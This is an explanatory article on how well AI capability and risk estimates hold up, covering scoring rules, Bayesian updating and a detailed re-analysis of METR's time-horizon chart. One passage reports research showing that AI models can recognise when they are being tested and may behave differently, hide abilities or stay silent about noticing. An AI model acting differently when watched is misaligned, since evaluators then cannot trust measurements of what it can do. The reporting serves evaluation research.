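# How well confident estimates of AI capability and risk hold up under new evidence

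## What makes an estimate of AI capability or risk robust

Forecasters, testing organisations and companies publish numerical estimates of AI capability and risk, such as how well a system writes software, in what year machines will outperform people at every task, or how likely a new system is to help someone do serious harm. Companies use these estimates when deciding whether to release a system, and governments use them when deciding how soon to act. Many are stated confidently, but whether that confidence was justified usually becomes clear only later, when someone runs a better test or finds a mistake, or when the predicted date passes.

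The word "model" has two meanings in this field. An AI model is a trained system such as Claude or GPT. A forecasting model is a set of equations that turns assumptions into an estimate, often about AI models.

An estimate of what an AI model can do now is a measurement, which anyone with access to the model can repeat. The main doubt is whether the result applies outside the test. An estimate of when a capability will arrive is a forecast, which can't be checked until the outcome is known. Until then, people can only see how the forecast changes. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review for the research organisation RAND, describes a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median date for machines outperforming humans at every task was 2047, 13 years earlier than in the 2022 survey. The median date for the full automation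 of labour was 2116, and wording alone can shift such answers by 10 to 15 years. An estimate of how likely a harm is can be even harder to check. If someone gives a disaster a 2% chance and it doesn't happen, that outcome was to be expected whether the true probability was 2% or 0.02%.

### Calibration and scores

A forecaster is calibrated if events happen about as often as their forecasts imply, so that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% probability occur. Checking calibration takes many forecasts, especially when the probabilities are near zero. Suppose someone gives a 1% probability to each of 100 unrelated accidents and none of them happens. The chance of that result is 37% if the true probability of each accident was 1%, and 90% if it was 0.1%, so the result is only weak evidence that 1% was too high.

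Calibration also isn't enough. In a city where it rains on 30% of days, a forecaster who says "30%" every morning is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help anyone tell which days will be rainy. Scoring rules address this by penalizing each forecast according to the outcome, so that sharp forecasts score better when they come true. The Brier score is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. The logarithmic score is minus the logarithm of the probability the forecaster gave to what happened.

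| Probability given to what happened | Brier score | Logarithmic score |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 0.0001 | 0.01 |
| 70% | 0.09 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| 30% | 0.49 | 1.20 |
| 1% | 0.98 | 4.61 |
| 0.1% | 0.998 | 6.91 |
| 0% | 1 | infinite |

Lower is better in both columns. Both scores are "strictly proper", which means that a forecaster gets the lowest expected penalty only by reporting what they believe. *Proper scoring rules for estimation and forecast evaluation* (Waghmare and Ziegel, 2025) traces the idea to the meteorologist Glenn Brier, who in 1950 wanted a score that a dishonest forecaster could not game. Someone who believes an event has probability q but reports p expects a Brier penalty of q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p², which rearranges to (p − q)² + q(1 − q). The second term does not depend on p, and the first is zero only when p equals q.

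The Brier and logarithmic scores differ most when a forecaster is nearly certain and wrong. A forecaster who was 99.9% sure and wrong does hardly worse on the Brier score than one who was 99% sure and wrong. On the logarithmic score the difference is large, and the penalty for being completely certain and wrong is infinite. Waghmare and Ziegel point out that proper scores can rank two imperfect forecasters in different orders even with unlimited data, so a claim that one forecaster beat another means little unless it names the score. *Classifier Calibration* (2021) notes that Brier's original score runs from 0 to 2. Many people now use half that value, so two reported Brier scores may be on different scales.

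Sarma and colleagues warn that forecasters who are calibrated on short, well-specified questions may be badly calibrated on long, vague ones. They found no resolved forecasts to score for artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define roughly as systems that do most economically valuable work at least as well as people.

### How far evidence should move an estimate

Bayes' rule determines how much a piece of evidence should change a probability. It is easiest to use with odds, which are the probability that a claim is true divided by the probability that it is false, so a probability of 95% is odds of 19 to 1. The new odds equal the old odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is the probability of the evidence if the claim is true divided by its probability if the claim is false.

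Suppose a test result is ten times more likely if a forecaster is wrong than if the forecaster is right. That result divides the odds that the forecaster is right by ten. A forecaster who was 95% confident started with odds of 19 to 1 and now has odds of 1.9 to 1, or about 66%. One who was 99.9% confident started with odds of 999 to 1 and now has odds of 99.9 to 1, which is still about 99%. A second, independent result of the same strength lowers the first forecaster's confidence to 16% and the other's to 91%.

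Estimates of 95% and 99.9% differ by a factor of more than 50 in odds, though they look close as percentages. A forecaster who gives the higher figure is in effect committing to remain confident after two serious pieces of contrary evidence. That is sometimes reasonable, but it takes a great deal of earlier evidence to justify, and it's fair to ask the forecaster for that evidence.

The likelihood ratio is itself a judgement, and people consistently misjudge it. In *Overinference from Weak Signals and Underinference from Strong Signals*, Augenblick, Lazarus and Thaler (2021) showed 500 people signals of 16 strengths about which of two states was true. Participants made too much of weak signals, treating the weakest as about twice as strong as they were, and too little of strong ones. They switched from overreacting to underreacting at signals that should move someone from 50% to 64%. On the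 economists' fitted curve, people would treat a ratio of ten as about five. If the same held for someone who was 95% confident and met contrary evidence of that strength, they would drop to about 78% instead of 66%. The economists found the same pattern in betting and stock-option prices, where people had real money at stake.

Bayes' rule also sets how much a belief should move in total, on average. Augenblick and colleagues explain that, for someone who follows the rule, the expected sum of squared changes in a belief equals the expected fall in uncertainty, measured as p(1 − p). If a forecaster starts at 95%, the squared changes should add up to 0.0475, on average, by the time the question resolves. A swing from 95% to 60% and back adds 0.245, about five times as much. One such swing could be bad luck, but a forecaster who makes them habitually is overreacting.

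The direction of past revisions also bears on how robust an estimate is. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026), a study of how AI agents revise their beliefs, relies on the principle that a rational agent can't predict which way its own next revision will go. If it expects to lower an estimate next month, it should lower it now. Sarma and colleagues report that predicted dates for AGI have moved earlier in surveys, prediction markets and forecasting models based on computing power, and they think the agreement between methods strengthens the signal. It may, but a community slow to absorb evidence would also produce a long run of revisions in one direction. The principle applies only loosely here, because a survey median isn't one person's belief.

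### Assumptions inside a forecasting model

Sensitivity analysis means changing the assumptions behind an estimate to see how far the result moves. For example, a forecast might assume that a capability has to double four times before it matters and that each doubling takes six months, which puts the date 24 months away. Changing only the doubling time, to between four and eight months, gives 16 to 32 months. Changing only the number of doublings, to between two and six, gives 12 to 36 months. The analyst can now see that the number of doublings is the input more worth measuring better, and might report a range of one to three years.

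Changing one input at a time would understate the uncertainty here, because the answer ranges from eight months to 48 when both inputs change together. The method never tests cases where several assumptions are wrong at once, and the share of combinations it misses grows quickly as inputs are added. In *Why So Many Published Sensitivity Analyses Are False*, Saltelli, Aleksankina and colleagues (2017) calculate that with ten inputs it leaves more than 99.75% of the possible combinations unexplored. They reviewed 280 highly cited papers from 19 fields and found that about a third used the method. It is sound only for linear models, where each input has the same effect regardless of the values of the others, and they could confirm linearity for only a few of the models they reviewed. They suggest the method is popular partly because an honest analysis may produce a wider range than whoever requested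 the estimate would accept.

All of this concerns parameter uncertainty, which is doubt about the values that go into the equations. Varying those values doesn't reveal model-form uncertainty, which is doubt about the equations themselves. Suppose a forecast assumes that every doubling takes six months, but each one after the first takes 10% less time than the one before. Four doublings then take just under 21 months instead of 24, a difference that noisy data could easily hide, but twenty take 53 months instead of 120. An analyst who kept the doubling time constant and varied it from four to eight months would get 80 to 160 months for twenty doublings, well above 53. The remedy is to run rival equations side by side. *A New Generation of Energy-Economy Modeling at the U.S. Energy Information Administration* (2025) describes a forecasting model split into modules for this reason, so that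 analysts can change the equations for one sector and see what happens.

Estimates of harm have the same weakness. If four safeguards each have a 50% chance of failing, the chance that all four fail is about 6% if they fail independently. It rises to 50% if a single cause makes them all fail together, even though each safeguard's own chance of failing is the same. Grossi (2025), in *What are the odds?*, makes a related argument about a published calculation of existential risk from AI, which is that for someone with no reason to favour one outcome over another, the relationships between the layers of protection make disaster more likely than it first appears.

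Even careful researchers often state ranges that are too narrow. *Not Normal* (Bailey, 2016) compared 41,000 measurements from medicine, physics and laboratory comparisons with other measurements of the same quantities. If the stated uncertainties had been right and errors had followed the usual bell curve, two results would differ by more than five times their combined uncertainty about six times in ten million. They differed by that much 12% of the time in the comparisons between laboratories and 2% of the time in medical research. One reason is that stated uncertainties leave out causes of error that nobody has thought of. Physicists measuring the mass of a subatomic particle near Geneva worked for years before they learned that current leaking from the local railway was disturbing their accelerator's magnets. Estimates about AI rest on much younger methods, and there's no obvious reason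 to expect their error bars to be more accurate.

### When conditions shift

A distribution shift is a difference between the conditions in which an estimate was made and those in which it is used. Probabilities that are well calibrated before a shift can be badly off after it. *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?* (Ovadia, Nado and Dillon, 2019) found that corrections that made image and text classifiers' stated confidence accurate on familiar data were not enough once the data changed.

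New tasks are the clearest test of whether an estimate is robust. A high score on a public test may reflect questions that the AI model saw in training. Sarma and colleagues cite an experiment in which researchers hid one of the answer options in a widely used knowledge test, and GPT-4 supplied the missing option 57% of the time. GPT-4 may therefore have seen the test in training, in which case its score is weak evidence of how well it would answer new questions.

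Testing AI models with new users can matter as much as testing them on new tasks. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, a randomised study with 1,298 participants, three AI models working alone identified the relevant medical conditions in 94.9% of cases. Members of the public who used the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, no better than people who used whatever source they liked. The 94.9% figure was an accurate measure of how the models performed alone, but not of how well patients would do with their help. The models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are old now, and the gap may have narrowed.

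Elicitation is the effort that testers put into getting an AI model's best performance through prompts, tools and computing budget. A model that fails with one set of prompts may succeed with another, so a user with more patience than the tester can get better performance than the estimate. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) measured whether AI models can tell a test from real use. They found that asking every model the same fixed questions noticeably understated the ability of some, because earlier researchers had chosen those questions for how well they worked on a single model.

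An estimate can also change what it predicts. *Performative Prediction* (2020) uses the example of a bank that predicts a borrower will default and so charges a higher interest rate, which makes default more likely. Forecasts about AI can have a similar effect by attracting money and talent or by prompting regulation. Sarma and colleagues compare them with Moore's law, the observation that computer chips improve at a steady pace. Gordon Moore himself came to see the law as more or less self-fulfilling, because firms feared falling behind that pace.

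AI models can also react to being tested. Li and colleagues gave 12 of them 746 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use, and asked which were which. The chance that a model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, where guessing would give 0.5. Each company's newest model did better than its older ones. A model that recognises a test might behave better than it otherwise would, behave worse because it thinks nothing is at stake, or hide an ability, so the resulting estimate can be too high or too low. Checking whether models mention being tested isn't enough to rule this out, because they can recognise a test without saying so. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites a UK AI Security Institute finding that Claude Opus 4.6, when asked afterwards, recognised 45.5% of tests, compared with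 12.5% for its predecessor, while the rate of unprompted mentions fell from 11.0% to 2.3%.

### The chance that the reasoning is flawed

Very small probabilities have a problem of their own. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, imagine a report that puts the chance of a catastrophe at one in a billion. What its authors have really estimated is the chance of catastrophe given that their argument is sound. Write X for the catastrophe and A for the argument's being sound, and the full probability is

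P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A).

Suppose analysts estimate a risk at one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that their argument is unsound, in which case the risk is one in a thousand. The total risk is then 0.99 × 0.000001 + 0.01 × 0.001, or about 11 in a million, and about 10 of those 11 come from the chance that the argument is unsound. Refining the estimate within the argument therefore makes little difference. Even if the analysts lowered it to one in a billion, the total would only fall to about 10 in a million.

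A 1% chance that an argument is seriously flawed isn't a pessimistic assumption. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that between 0.1% and 1% of biomedical papers would be retracted if every journal got the scrutiny of the best ones, and only glaring flaws lead to retraction. Hospital staff get drug doses wrong about 1% to 2% of the time, even with lives at stake. In the paper's main example, the safety of particle colliders, one influential analysis used an argument of about 30 steps to put the risk of a planet-destroying reaction below two in a billion per year. An error rate of one in 10,000 per step would give that argument a 0.3% chance of being wrong. The argument in fact wrongly treated the Earth's survival so far as evidence of safety, although nobody would be around to observe the alternative. The collider ran for five years before two researchers noticed this gap.

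Ord and his co-authors sort such flaws into failures of theory, model and calculation, because the usual split between parameter and model uncertainty doesn't cover arithmetic errors or mistaken background theories. The designers of a 1954 American nuclear test understood the physics well enough, but they left one reaction out of their model, and the bomb yielded 15 megatons instead of the four to eight they had predicted.

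The weak point, which the paper acknowledges, is that people often have very little idea how probable catastrophe is if the argument fails. In the example above, changing that figure from one in a thousand to one in ten thousand lowers the total to about two in a million, and changing it to one in ten raises it to about a thousand in a million. The formula is therefore useful for showing that an estimate has left out a number, but the total it produces isn't trustworthy. Unknown errors could as easily lower a middling estimate as raise it, but an estimate already close to zero has almost no room to fall. The paper also applies the argument to itself. If there is a 90% chance that it is wrong and that the report's one in a billion should be taken at face value, the remaining 10% still raises the estimate about a hundredfold.

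The chance that an argument is flawed matters most when the estimated probability is tiny, and much of the debate about AI concerns larger probabilities. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) describes the probabilities people give for an AI disaster as "very far from tiny", and a small chance of error hardly changes an estimate of 10%. It does matter for near-certain claims that a particular AI model cannot do something dangerous. Companies may make such claims in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to deploy. *Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* (Barrett, Fox and colleagues, 2025) examined a fragment of a safety case about cyberattacks. The fragment had only seven components, but 95% confidence in the whole required about 99.3% confidence in each, assuming that the components are independent and the conclusion needs all of them. Adding a second argument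 that reaches the same conclusion by a separate route helps much more than refining the first. In the one-in-a-million example, two independent arguments, each with a 1% chance of failure, would reduce the total from 11 in a million to about 1.1 in a million. But truly independent arguments are hard to find when the same team runs the same tests on the same AI model.

### Robust estimates

Ord and colleagues distinguish robust estimates from conservative ones, because choosing pessimistic inputs doesn't protect against errors in the theory, the model or the arithmetic. A robust estimate can change with new evidence, but by amounts its stated uncertainty allowed for. Suppose a forecaster gives 2029 to 2040 as the likely range for some capability, then moves the central date from 2034 to 2031. The new date is still within the original range. A forecaster who gave 2033 to 2035 and made the same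 change was overconfident, even if 2031 turns out to be right. Similarly, lowering a probability from 95% to 66% requires a result about ten times more likely if the claim is false than if it is true. Lowering it from 99.9% to 66% requires a result about 500 times more likely, so a forecaster who does that after an ordinary test never had grounds for 99.9%.

A range is useful only if it is narrow enough that evidence could show it to be wrong. A range from next year to 2150 will be consistent with almost any evidence, but it won't help anyone make decisions, such as where to set a decision threshold, the estimated level of capability or risk at which a company's rules require it to act.

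## METR's measurements of the length of task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit research organisation, publishes a chart that many people treat as the main record of AI progress. It plots AI models' time horizons against their release dates. A model's time horizon is the length of task it completes with a stated probability, where length is the time a skilled person needs for the task. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (Kwa et al., March 2025) introduced the measure because it was unclear what rising scores on AI tests meant in practice, and an hour of a programmer's work is easier to picture than a score of 62%.

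People use METR's chart to estimate how long a task the best AI models can complete now and how quickly that length doubles. The first estimate has turned out to be unreliable. The second has held up better under re-analysis, although task length has grown faster than the original doubling time of seven months predicted.

### From timed people to a time horizon

METR first times professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, with about five years' experience on average, whom it pays to do tasks as quickly as they can. The tasks take from about a second to more than 20 hours, and a program scores nearly every attempt as a pass or a fail. A task's length is the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person succeeds in one hour and another in four, the length is two hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports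 that people typically made about four attempts at each task. For 29% of the tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

METR then gives each AI model the same tasks and instructions, along with software that lets it act on a computer, and runs it six to eight times per task. Staff look for runs in which the AI model passed by exploiting a flaw in the scoring, and re-score them. The AI model's own speed doesn't affect its time horizon. METR explains on its current results page, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, that AI models are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. A time horizon of two hours therefore doesn't mean that an AI model can work alone for two hours, though it is often misread that way.

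The next step is to fit a logistic curve for each AI model. This is an S-shaped curve that falls from near-certain success on very short tasks to near-certain failure on very long ones:

P(success) = 1 / (1 + e^(−β(log h − log t)))

Here t is the task's length in human time, h is the 50% time horizon, and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The formula is simpler in terms of odds, because the odds of success are just (h/t)^β. When t equals h, the odds are 1 to 1. An 80% chance of success means odds of 4 to 1, which gives

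80% time horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β).

Suppose the 50% horizon, h, is 12 hours and β is 0.6, which is roughly METR's fit for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. Each doubling of a task's length then cuts the odds of success by about a third, and the 80% horizon is only 1 hour 11 minutes. If β were 1 and h stayed the same, the 80% horizon would be three hours. Both horizons come from the same two-parameter curve, so the 80% horizon is not an independent check on the 50% horizon. If an AI model improves only on the hardest tasks, its 80% horizon can even fall, because its curve becomes flatter.

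METR picks the h and β that make the observed passes and failures most likely, which is the same as minimising the logarithmic score. The tasks fall into about 80 families of between one and 20 similar tasks, and METR divides each task's weight by the square root of its family's size. A family of 16 therefore has four times the total weight of a family of one.

METR calculates the uncertainty range with a bootstrap, refitting the curve many times to random resamples of the data. For each resample, it draws task families at random, allowing repeats, then tasks within each family and attempts within each task. The range is the middle 95% of the resulting horizons. It shows how much the estimate depends on which tasks METR happened to include, but doesn't cover errors in the human times or in the assumed shape of the curve.

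When an AI model has a 50% success rate on tasks of a given length, the kind of task often nearly settles whether it will succeed. GPT-5, for example, had a time horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded on about a third, always failed on another third and had mixed results on the rest. Nguyen and Fithian found the same pattern across 26 AI models. Repeated runs of a model on the same task all ended the same way in 83% of cases, compared with about 60% expected if the runs were independent.

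### The seven-month trend and Time Horizon 1.1

The first version of the chart showed the time horizon of the best AI models doubling about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. Claude 3.7 Sonnet then had the longest time horizon, at 56 minutes, with a METR interval of about half an hour to an hour and a half. Nine months later, one of the paper's main authors wrote for METR that the important results were the slope and the date it implied for a time horizon of one working month (167 hours), which was 2030. The author had "no idea" whether the true horizon of Claude Opus 4.5, which METR had estimated at 4 hours 49 minutes, was closer to three and a half hours or six and a half.

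In January 2026, METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* added 73 tasks to the test, removed 15 and revised 53, which raised the total from 170 to 228. The number of tasks estimated to take people eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR had human completion times for only five of those 31 and relied on estimates for the other 26.

The revision lowered the estimates for two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised the estimate for GPT-5 by 55%, from 138 minutes to 214. It mostly lowered estimates for older AI models and raised them for newer ones, which made the trend steeper.

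| AI models released since | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR had not re-tested the AI models from before 2023, so the first row combines old and new estimates. In the other two rows, the new tasks shorten the doubling time by about a fifth. The starting year makes a much bigger difference, so a doubling time quoted without it is incomplete. On the new tasks, the trend since 2024 is more than twice as fast as the trend since 2019.

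Nearly all the new estimates fell within the old intervals, but this was an easy test. METR points out that those intervals describe what would happen with an entirely new set of tasks, whereas 155 of the 228 tasks had carried over from the old set. METR thinks the new tasks differ slightly in difficulty from the old ones, and admits it had no strict rule for choosing them.

The switch also tested the effect of elicitation, because METR simultaneously changed the software it used to run the AI models. On the original tasks, GPT-4o and o3 did measurably better with the old software, and o3's estimated task length was 94 minutes with the old software and 78 with the new. The difference almost disappeared on the new tasks.

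### A correction, and a test that became too easy

On March 3, 2026, METR corrected a mistake in its calculations. Its code had included regularization, a penalty that pulled β towards zero, which made every curve a little too flat. The correction lowered the 50% horizons of recent AI models by up to 20% and changed those of older models less.

The difference arises because the strongest AI models were running out of tasks they couldn't do. If a model succeeds on 75% of four-hour tasks and the data include few longer tasks, its 50% horizon depends on how steeply the curve falls from 75% to 50%. The curve reaches 50% at about 16 hours with β at 0.8, and at about 25 hours with β at 0.6. The four-hour results are the same in both cases, so most of the difference comes from extrapolation.

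After the correction, METR put Claude Opus 4.6's time horizon at 11 hours 59 minutes, with an interval from about five hours to about 66. The upper end was more than twice the length of the longest task in the suite. The test was saturated, meaning that AI models scored too high for it to distinguish between them. In April, Lee (2026) wrote in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview, with a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

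The regularization mistake had raised the question of what else might be wrong with METR's analysis. In a March 2026 note, METR tried many reasonable variations on the analysis and reported how much they changed the estimate for Opus 4.6.

| Change to the analysis | 50% time horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 |
|---|---|
| None (corrected estimate) | 11 h 59 min |
| Every task under 15 minutes counted as a success | about 9 h |
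| Adjustment for errors in human times | 7 h 38 min |
| Private tasks only | 7 h 11 min |
| Private tasks only, with the adjustment for errors | 5 h 20 min |

In the second row, Opus 4.6's 50% horizon falls by a quarter even though the model is credited with successes it didn't have. This happens because the logarithmic score heavily penalizes a curve for failures on tasks where it predicts almost certain success. A steep curve predicts this for very short tasks, so even a few failures there make the fitted curve flatter, and a flatter curve crosses 50% at a longer task length. When METR replaced these careless failures with successes, the curve steepened, the 50% horizon dropped by about three hours, and the 80% horizon nearly doubled to more than two hours.

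The private-task result depends on a handful of tasks. METR had published about 15% of its suite, including five long research tasks from RE-Bench, and Opus 4.6 did far better than its predecessor on four of those five. Anthropic told METR that it had not trained on the public tasks, and simple checks turned up no sign of memorised answers. METR suspects that Opus 4.6 is just good at optimisation problems, which these tasks are. If so, the higher figure is legitimate. For most models, leaving out the public tasks changed the 50% horizon by only 5% to 10%.

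METR was least sure about errors in its figures for how long tasks take humans. It calculated that 80% of individual attempts fall within a factor of three of a task's true length, and 80% of expert estimates within a factor of four. These errors don't cancel out among the tasks that look longest, because those are disproportionately tasks whose length was overestimated. To gauge the effect, METR added more random error to the times, measured how much the horizons rose, and extrapolated back to zero error. This suggested that correcting for the errors would lower the published figure for Opus 4.6 by 25% to 40%, depending on the variant. The method is rough, and for leading AI models METR could not rule out a reduction as small as zero or as large as 60%. A cruder check, which capped every task at eight hours, lowered recent horizons by 10% to 15%.

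METR correctly concluded that its reasonable alternatives generally stayed within the published interval, but that interval runs from five to 66 hours, so few alternatives were likely to fall outside it. The direction of the changes is more informative, because most of the alternatives lowered the 50% horizon. If the estimate were as likely to be too low as too high, about half of such checks should raise it. Twelve hours was probably too high for Opus 4.6, and something between five and nine hours fits the evidence better.

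### The November 2026 update

*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on November 20, reports results from a task suite extended with harder tasks to address saturation. Public AI models reached horizons of up to 27 hours on new tasks with checkable answers, and horizons doubled about every 3.6 months. On METR's coding and optimisation tasks, AI models usually matched or beat the skilled people who had tried the same tasks.

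The original trend, starting from a one-hour horizon in March 2025 and doubling every seven months, predicts a horizon of about seven hours by November 2026. METR measured almost four times that. METR's interval for the doubling time on its original tasks was 162 to 223 days, and even 162 days gives only about 14 hours. The new tasks may account for some of the gap. But METR calculated the interval with a bootstrap, which reflected uncertainty about the choice of tasks and couldn't account for the chance that the pace itself would change. The forecast failed because of this second kind of uncertainty, called model-form uncertainty.

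METR's November figure of 3.6 months is about 110 days, which lies between the 131 and 89 days it had found in January for AI models released since 2023 and since 2024, respectively. The November figure therefore confirms that progress has been faster than the 2019–2025 average, but the drop from seven months to 4.3 and then 3.6 doesn't show that progress sped up during 2026.

The 27-hour figure is also less well supported than the first measurements. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that most human times in the new suite are estimates. If they are as noisy as METR's earlier estimates, a fifth are off by more than a factor of four. Random errors partly cancel out over enough tasks, but if the estimators tended to overestimate how long people need, the result would be too high. METR could reduce this uncertainty by paying people to do more of the long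 tasks, but each takes an expert several days, and many people will fail the hardest ones.

METR also included tasks that require judgment, where no program can check the answer. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), a summary of reporting by MIT Technology Review, one task asked AI models to design new tests of AI that METR could use in its research. METR's staff scored the designs and considered none useful. AI models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They did make some progress on test design, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for Claude Opus 5.5.

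No one can convert those grades into a doubling time, because the tasks are few, the scale is coarse, and the graders judged usefulness to their own organisation. Matt Putz, who co-wrote the update, expects trends on such work to stay hard to establish. This matters because companies train AI models heavily on problems that a computer can check, and METR's main suite consists of such problems. METR's earlier note on limitations found no easy way around this. Anything that a program can grade can also serve as training material, so a tester who wants gradable tasks that don't overstate AI models' abilities has to make them more realistic than the companies' own.

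### Errors in the level and errors in the slope

Some errors change the horizons METR reports without changing their doubling time. If the time recorded for humans to complete each task were double the true value, every horizon would be doubled too. On METR's logarithmic plot, the line would move up by one doubling, but its slope, which gives the doubling time, would stay the same.

Errors that grow with task length change the slope of the trend. METR's original suite covered a range of about 10,000 to 1 in task length, or roughly 13 doublings. If the longest tasks were really half as long as METR thought and the shortest were correct, one of those doublings would not be real, and the long-run doubling time would be about 8% too short. The limitations note cites this wide range as a reason for confidence in the trend. That argument is sound for the trend since 2019 but weaker for recent years,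 which cover fewer doublings. Between March 2025 and November 2026 the best horizon rose from one hour to 27, or 4.75 doublings at one every 4.2 months. If one of those doublings were not real, the figure would be 5.3 months. In 2025, METR's Tom Cunningham pointed out that an error in the length of long tasks could distort estimates of how much progress had sped up that year.

*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, tested how uncertainty about human completion times affects METR's results. METR treats the time a human needs for each task as exact. The post replaced each time with a range that reflected how few people had tried the task, how many had failed, and whether the time was only an estimate. Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The horizons themselves were less stable, with the intervals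 around individual horizons widening by 14%. A systematic error in the human times as large as the usual difference between people would shift horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

Counting failed human attempts raised horizons by 28% to 47%. If someone gives up on a task after six hours, the task probably takes more than six hours, and METR's method discards that information. METR had earlier defended excluding failed attempts, saying that people often failed for reasons unrelated to the task's length. Both positions are reasonable. Most of the corrections in METR's March note lower horizons, so this one partly offsets them.

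METR may have given its hardest tasks to its best people, which would make those tasks look shorter than if average professionals had done them. The measured horizons of the newest AI models would then be too low, and the real doubling time would be shorter than the chart shows. ErnestScribbler could not test for this bias and has asked METR for the data.

Nguyen and Fithian questioned a different assumption, that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI models by the same amount. They replaced the logarithm of human time in METR's formula with a flexible curve fitted to the data. Their fuller version also used item-response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates each question's difficulty from who gets it right. This allows two tasks of the same length to differ in difficulty.

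They found that tasks get steadily harder for AI models as the time a human needs increases, except between about two and 30 minutes, where difficulty hardly rises. Most 20-minute tasks are little harder than three-minute ones. Going from a horizon of three minutes to one of 30 is therefore a much smaller improvement than going from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look the same on METR's chart. Several AI models with horizons between two and 15 minutes, including GPT-4o, got estimates substantially different from METR's, some of them outside METR's 95% intervals.

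The two statisticians tested their curves by predicting results on families of tasks left out of the fit. Their curves predicted better than METR's approach under all 12 combinations of scoring rule and weighting they tried. They compared against the variant of METR's approach with a single β for every AI model, which made the test harder because METR's own checks had found that this variant predicted unseen tasks best. Most of the gain came from AI models in the flat region, so the new curves change the estimates for recent models less.

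Nguyen and Fithian also estimated each AI model's overall ability without converting it to human time. Once rescaled to fit METR's chart, these scores nearly matched METR's published horizons, and were closer to them than Nguyen and Fithian's own horizons were. METR's chart may therefore be a good record of general ability on software tasks, but with somewhat inaccurate labels in minutes and hours. That would explain why the trend holds up much better under re-analysis than the individual numbers do. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential growth. METR's formula doesn't assume this growth, because it doesn't use release dates.

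They also warn that there is no reason to expect longer tasks to follow the same pattern. Another flat stretch beyond 30 hours would make horizons rise sharply with little real improvement, and a steep one would make progress appear to stall. Outside software, the link between human time and AI success can break down. METR found only a weak link on questions about videos. OpenAI found no link between success and price on SWE-Lancer, a test built from paid programming jobs, although price should roughly reflect the hours involved.

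### Exponential or faster

Critics have argued that METR's data can't distinguish exponential growth, in which the doubling time is constant, from growth in which the doubling time keeps shrinking. METR replies that its 2025 paper compared the options and found that an exponential fitted much better than a straight line or a hyperbola, a curve that reaches infinity at a finite date. METR rejected an S-shaped trend because it saw no sign of slowing, and because small changes in the data would greatly change the ceiling such a curve predicts.

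The comparison covered AI models released up to March 2025, and later models have weakened it. In *Have AI capabilities accelerated*, the research group Epoch AI fitted several curves to four measures of AI progress and checked how well each curve predicted data not used to fit it. The group found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four measures, including METR's 50% horizon, and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Progress may have stepped up once to a faster but constant pace, or it may still be accelerating. A few years of data from a few dozen AI models aren't enough to tell which. METR's objection to S-shaped curves applies here too, because a slight bend in the recent data leads to very different forecasts.

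METR's limitations note says there is a good argument that the doubling time of AI time horizons will eventually shorten. An AI that could do everything people can would have an infinite time horizon, which growth at a constant doubling time would never reach. But the argument doesn't establish when the doubling time will start to shorten, and forecasts based on METR's trend depend heavily on the timing.

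### The date of a one-month time horizon

Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes log₂(167/27), or about 2.6 doublings. To show how much each kind of error matters, the table gives the wait in months at three doubling times, for the published level and for the two levels that ErnestScribbler's factor of 2.3 allows.

| Doubling time | Level is 27 hours | True level is 12 hours | True level is 62 hours |
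|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 18 | 27 | 10 |
| 4.3 months | 11 | 16 | 6 |
| 3.6 months | 9.5 | 14 | 5 |

A 2.3-fold error in the level moves the date by a little over four months at the fastest rate and by more than eight at the slowest, so errors in the level matter less when the trend is faster. With the level fixed at 27 hours, the choice of doubling time moves the date by nearly nine months. Changing both gives a range of five to 27 months, and even the slow end falls before 2030, the year the original trend had suggested.

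The shape of the trend hardly affects this date. If the first doubling took 3.6 months and each later one took 10% less time than the one before, the wait would be 8.7 months instead of 9.5. For a horizon of one working year (2,000 hours), the same change shortens the wait from 22 months to 17. METR's data can therefore support a rough date for a one-month horizon on this type of task, but they are much weaker evidence about horizons of several years, which nobody has defined properly. People do projects of that length with colleagues and managers, while every task in METR's original suite is self-contained.

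### Time horizons at 80% and in real work

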